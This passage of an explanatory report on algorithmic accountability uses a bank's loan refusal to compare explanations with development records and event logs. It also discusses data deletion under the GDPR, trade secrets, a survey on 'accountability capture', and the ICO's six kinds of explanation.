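Even complete records may not explain a decision. Suppose the bank uses a large language model, and the developer has stored every training text, every version of the code, the random seeds, the finished parameters and the name of each person who approved a release. The bank has logged the applicant's file and the refusal. If the training data come to ten trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 57,000 years to read them all,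 and would still not know why the model refused the applicant.

With the stored parameters, an investigator could rerun the case and, if the software allowed an exact repetition, get the same refusal. That would prove that the records were accurate, but it would not explain the refusal. To learn more, the investigator would have to change something in the file, such as removing one missed payment, and see whether the model now approved the loan. Counterfactual explanations work this way, so they require someone to run the experiment that the records make possible.

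The table sets out what each source could contribute to the applicant's questions under the original formula.

| Question | Explanation of the score | Development record | Event log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lowered her score? | Answers it, relative to a chosen comparison | General weights only | The inputs, but not their effects |
| Did the bank count the right bills? | No | The intended definition of a missed payment | The bills and their status, if logged |
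| Why does a missed payment cost ten points? | No | The training data and method | No |
| Would a different income have been enough? | Yes, through a counterfactual | Only if someone runs the formula | Only if someone runs the formula |
| Which version decided her case? | No | What each version contains | Yes, if logged |

If the bank has good records but no explanation, someone can often produce an explanation later, whereas nobody can recover the status of a phone bill two years ago from the number 44 if there is no log. A bank that had to postpone one of them should therefore start with the log. This does little to help a person who needs an explanation this month to apply elsewhere. For a very large model, the later explanation may also never be complete, because researchers cannot yet turn billions of parameters into a full list of reasons.

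### Logs and the deletion of personal data

Keeping everything and explaining everything conflicts with data protection law. Under three common principles cited in *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), organisations should use personal data only for specific purposes, collect no more than they need, and keep it no longer than necessary. But an organisation that doesn't yet know what an investigator will ask has a reason to record as much as it can.

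Deleting data can also undermine a system's accountability. The study mentions the litigation over South Wales Police's use of face recognition. The force deleted the images of people whom the system had not matched, which protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

Under the GDPR, the applicant's right to have her data erased has exceptions for data that a law requires the bank to keep or that somebody needs for a legal claim. If the bank no longer needs her data but she needs them for a claim, she also has the right to ask it to keep them and use them for almost nothing else. This right may suit her better, but she has to know that she might have a claim before the bank deletes the evidence.

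A more selective log would reduce the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy. A few log entries are enough to settle the dispute over her phone bill, and a full copy of her bank statements would add much private information but little evidence. But an unexpected fault might lie in the details the bank left out. Kroll described the design of records that respect privacy as an active research area with many open questions.

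### Trade secrets

Explanations and records expose different secrets. Enough explanations can reveal the weights of a simple formula, while a development record can reveal a company's strategy, its constraints and the values behind a product. Selbst and Barocas expect companies to resist publishing such records, even records that do not disclose the model.

They therefore suggest that some documentation could stay private until an event such as a lawsuit opens it to scrutiny. This resembles the review by an authority or court that the CJEU required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The approach protects secrets fairly well, but it depends on someone having enough information to start a case.

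Górski doubts that full disclosure would help consumers much. He thinks that even with the source code, weights and training data, they would not know what to do about a refusal. In many disputes, this makes secrecy a smaller problem than it looks. The bank can name the two bills behind the applicant's count, which are facts about her own life, without revealing anything about the formula.

A discrimination claim is harder to settle this way, because finding out whether the formula disadvantages a group requires access to the model or to many decisions, and possibly to the reasons for its design. A company most wants to protect exactly this information, so an independent examiner bound to secrecy may be the best compromise.

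### How record-keeping changes the people who keep records

Records and explanations also draw on the same limited staff and computing power. Logging can slow a system down, and according to Chappidi and colleagues, a mobile app can generate gigabytes of audit data within minutes. Engineers who build a logging system have less time to improve explanations, and a team that polishes its explanations may neglect the tests that Kroll considers more important.

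Chappidi and colleagues did not measure this displacement, but they studied a less obvious drawback of record-keeping, which is that it changes the work it is supposed to make visible. Their term "accountability capture" builds on Philip Agre's work from the 1990s. Agre observed that organisations rearrange human activities so that computers can track them. The organisations first divide an activity into units a computer can recognise, and then get people to work in those units.

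In one of the study's examples, a company counts how often employees use their badges to enter the building, and some come in, have a coffee and leave. The company may then start recording how long they stay, and employees will adapt to that measure too. The record gets longer each time without necessarily becoming a better account of anyone's work.

To see whether something similar happens with algorithmic systems, the researchers used the online recruitment platform Prolific to screen 400 professionals with software development experience. They invited those who had worked with or managed algorithmic systems to take a full survey, until they had 100 responses. The respondents came from 21 countries and included developers, consultants and data scientists. They answered multiple-choice questions and could add comments.

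| Statement about the respondent's organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Record-keeping has changed the organisation | 58% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Employees have tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
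| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
| It has to record information it would prefer not to record | 16% |

Of the 58 respondents who reported changes in their organisation, 50 considered them positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful or taken documentation more seriously. Others described people who became less active or even depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

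One respondent reported seeing people change large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit, which should worry anyone who relies on records. A trail of chained hashes could reveal such edits, but a stricter system might encourage people to enter convenient figures from the start.

The survey establishes that resistance happens and that organisations often use the same records to supervise their staff, but it is modest evidence and cannot establish how common resistance is. Respondents reported on colleagues' behaviour, which they may have misjudged, and most had no more than five years of experience. The survey included no comparison with organisations that keep fewer records. Even in a random sample of 100 people, a result of 23% would be compatible with a true share of about 16% to 32%, and people who take paid online surveys are not a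 random sample.

If records are also used to monitor staff, staff have a reason to write less in them. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations might restrict this use, which would probably lead staff to write more honestly.

### Records presented as explanations

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, avoids choosing between records and explanations by defining explanation broadly. Its *What goes into an explanation?* lists six kinds of explanation, most of which consist of information a company would find in its records.

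| Kind of explanation | What it could tell the applicant | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Which facts lowered her score, and how | The model and the event log |
| Responsibility | Who built and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Development record and the bank's own files |
| Data | Which bills the bank counted, where they came from, and which past loans trained the formula | Event log and development record |
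| Fairness | What the company did about bias, and how the bank treated similar people | Test results and other decisions |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | Test results |
| Impact | What a refusal could mean for her, and how the bank considered the effects on society | Assessments made before and during use |

Of the ICO's types of explanation, only the rationale explanation corresponds closely to methods that compute feature attributions or counterfactuals. The ICO also divides explanations into process-based and outcome-based ones. A process-based data explanation describes how the company collected and checked its training data, while an outcome-based one lists the data used in a particular decision.

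The ICO describes the main aim as justifying a particular result to the person it affects, which sounds much like Górski's standard. To justify a result under its guidance, an organisation should both show that the people involved designed and used the system responsibly, as Kroll wants, and make the reasoning behind the outcome clear, as Vredenburgh wants.

A bank that thinks of an explanation as a list of weights will send the applicant only the weights. If it follows the ICO's list, it may also send her the input data and their sources, which the guidance states lets people challenge a decision based on incorrect data. She would then see the disputed phone bill without having to know to ask for it.

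The broad definition also lets an organisation choose which kinds of explanation to provide. It may not need to provide all six, and under the guidance it should select them according to the context and the audience. A bank could tell the applicant how carefully the company had tested the formula and whom to phone, and call that an explanation, although she would still not know what had counted against her. The GDPR would limit this for automated decisions, but the guidance would not, because ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes it as good practice and not a statutory code.

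The old division also appears in the guidance. The ICO's *The principles to follow* assigns the rationale and data explanations to transparency, and the responsibility explanation to accountability, which covers how the organisation made its design process traceable and auditable. Different staff handle these two tasks, and a company can still do one well and the other badly.

The ICO's list describes what people should receive better than a choice between explanations and records does, but it mostly renames the practical conflicts. The bank must still decide how long to keep the list of bills, how much of the formula to reveal and how many people to assign to the work. If it has deleted the list by the time the applicant complains, it can tell her in its data explanation only that she had two missed payments.
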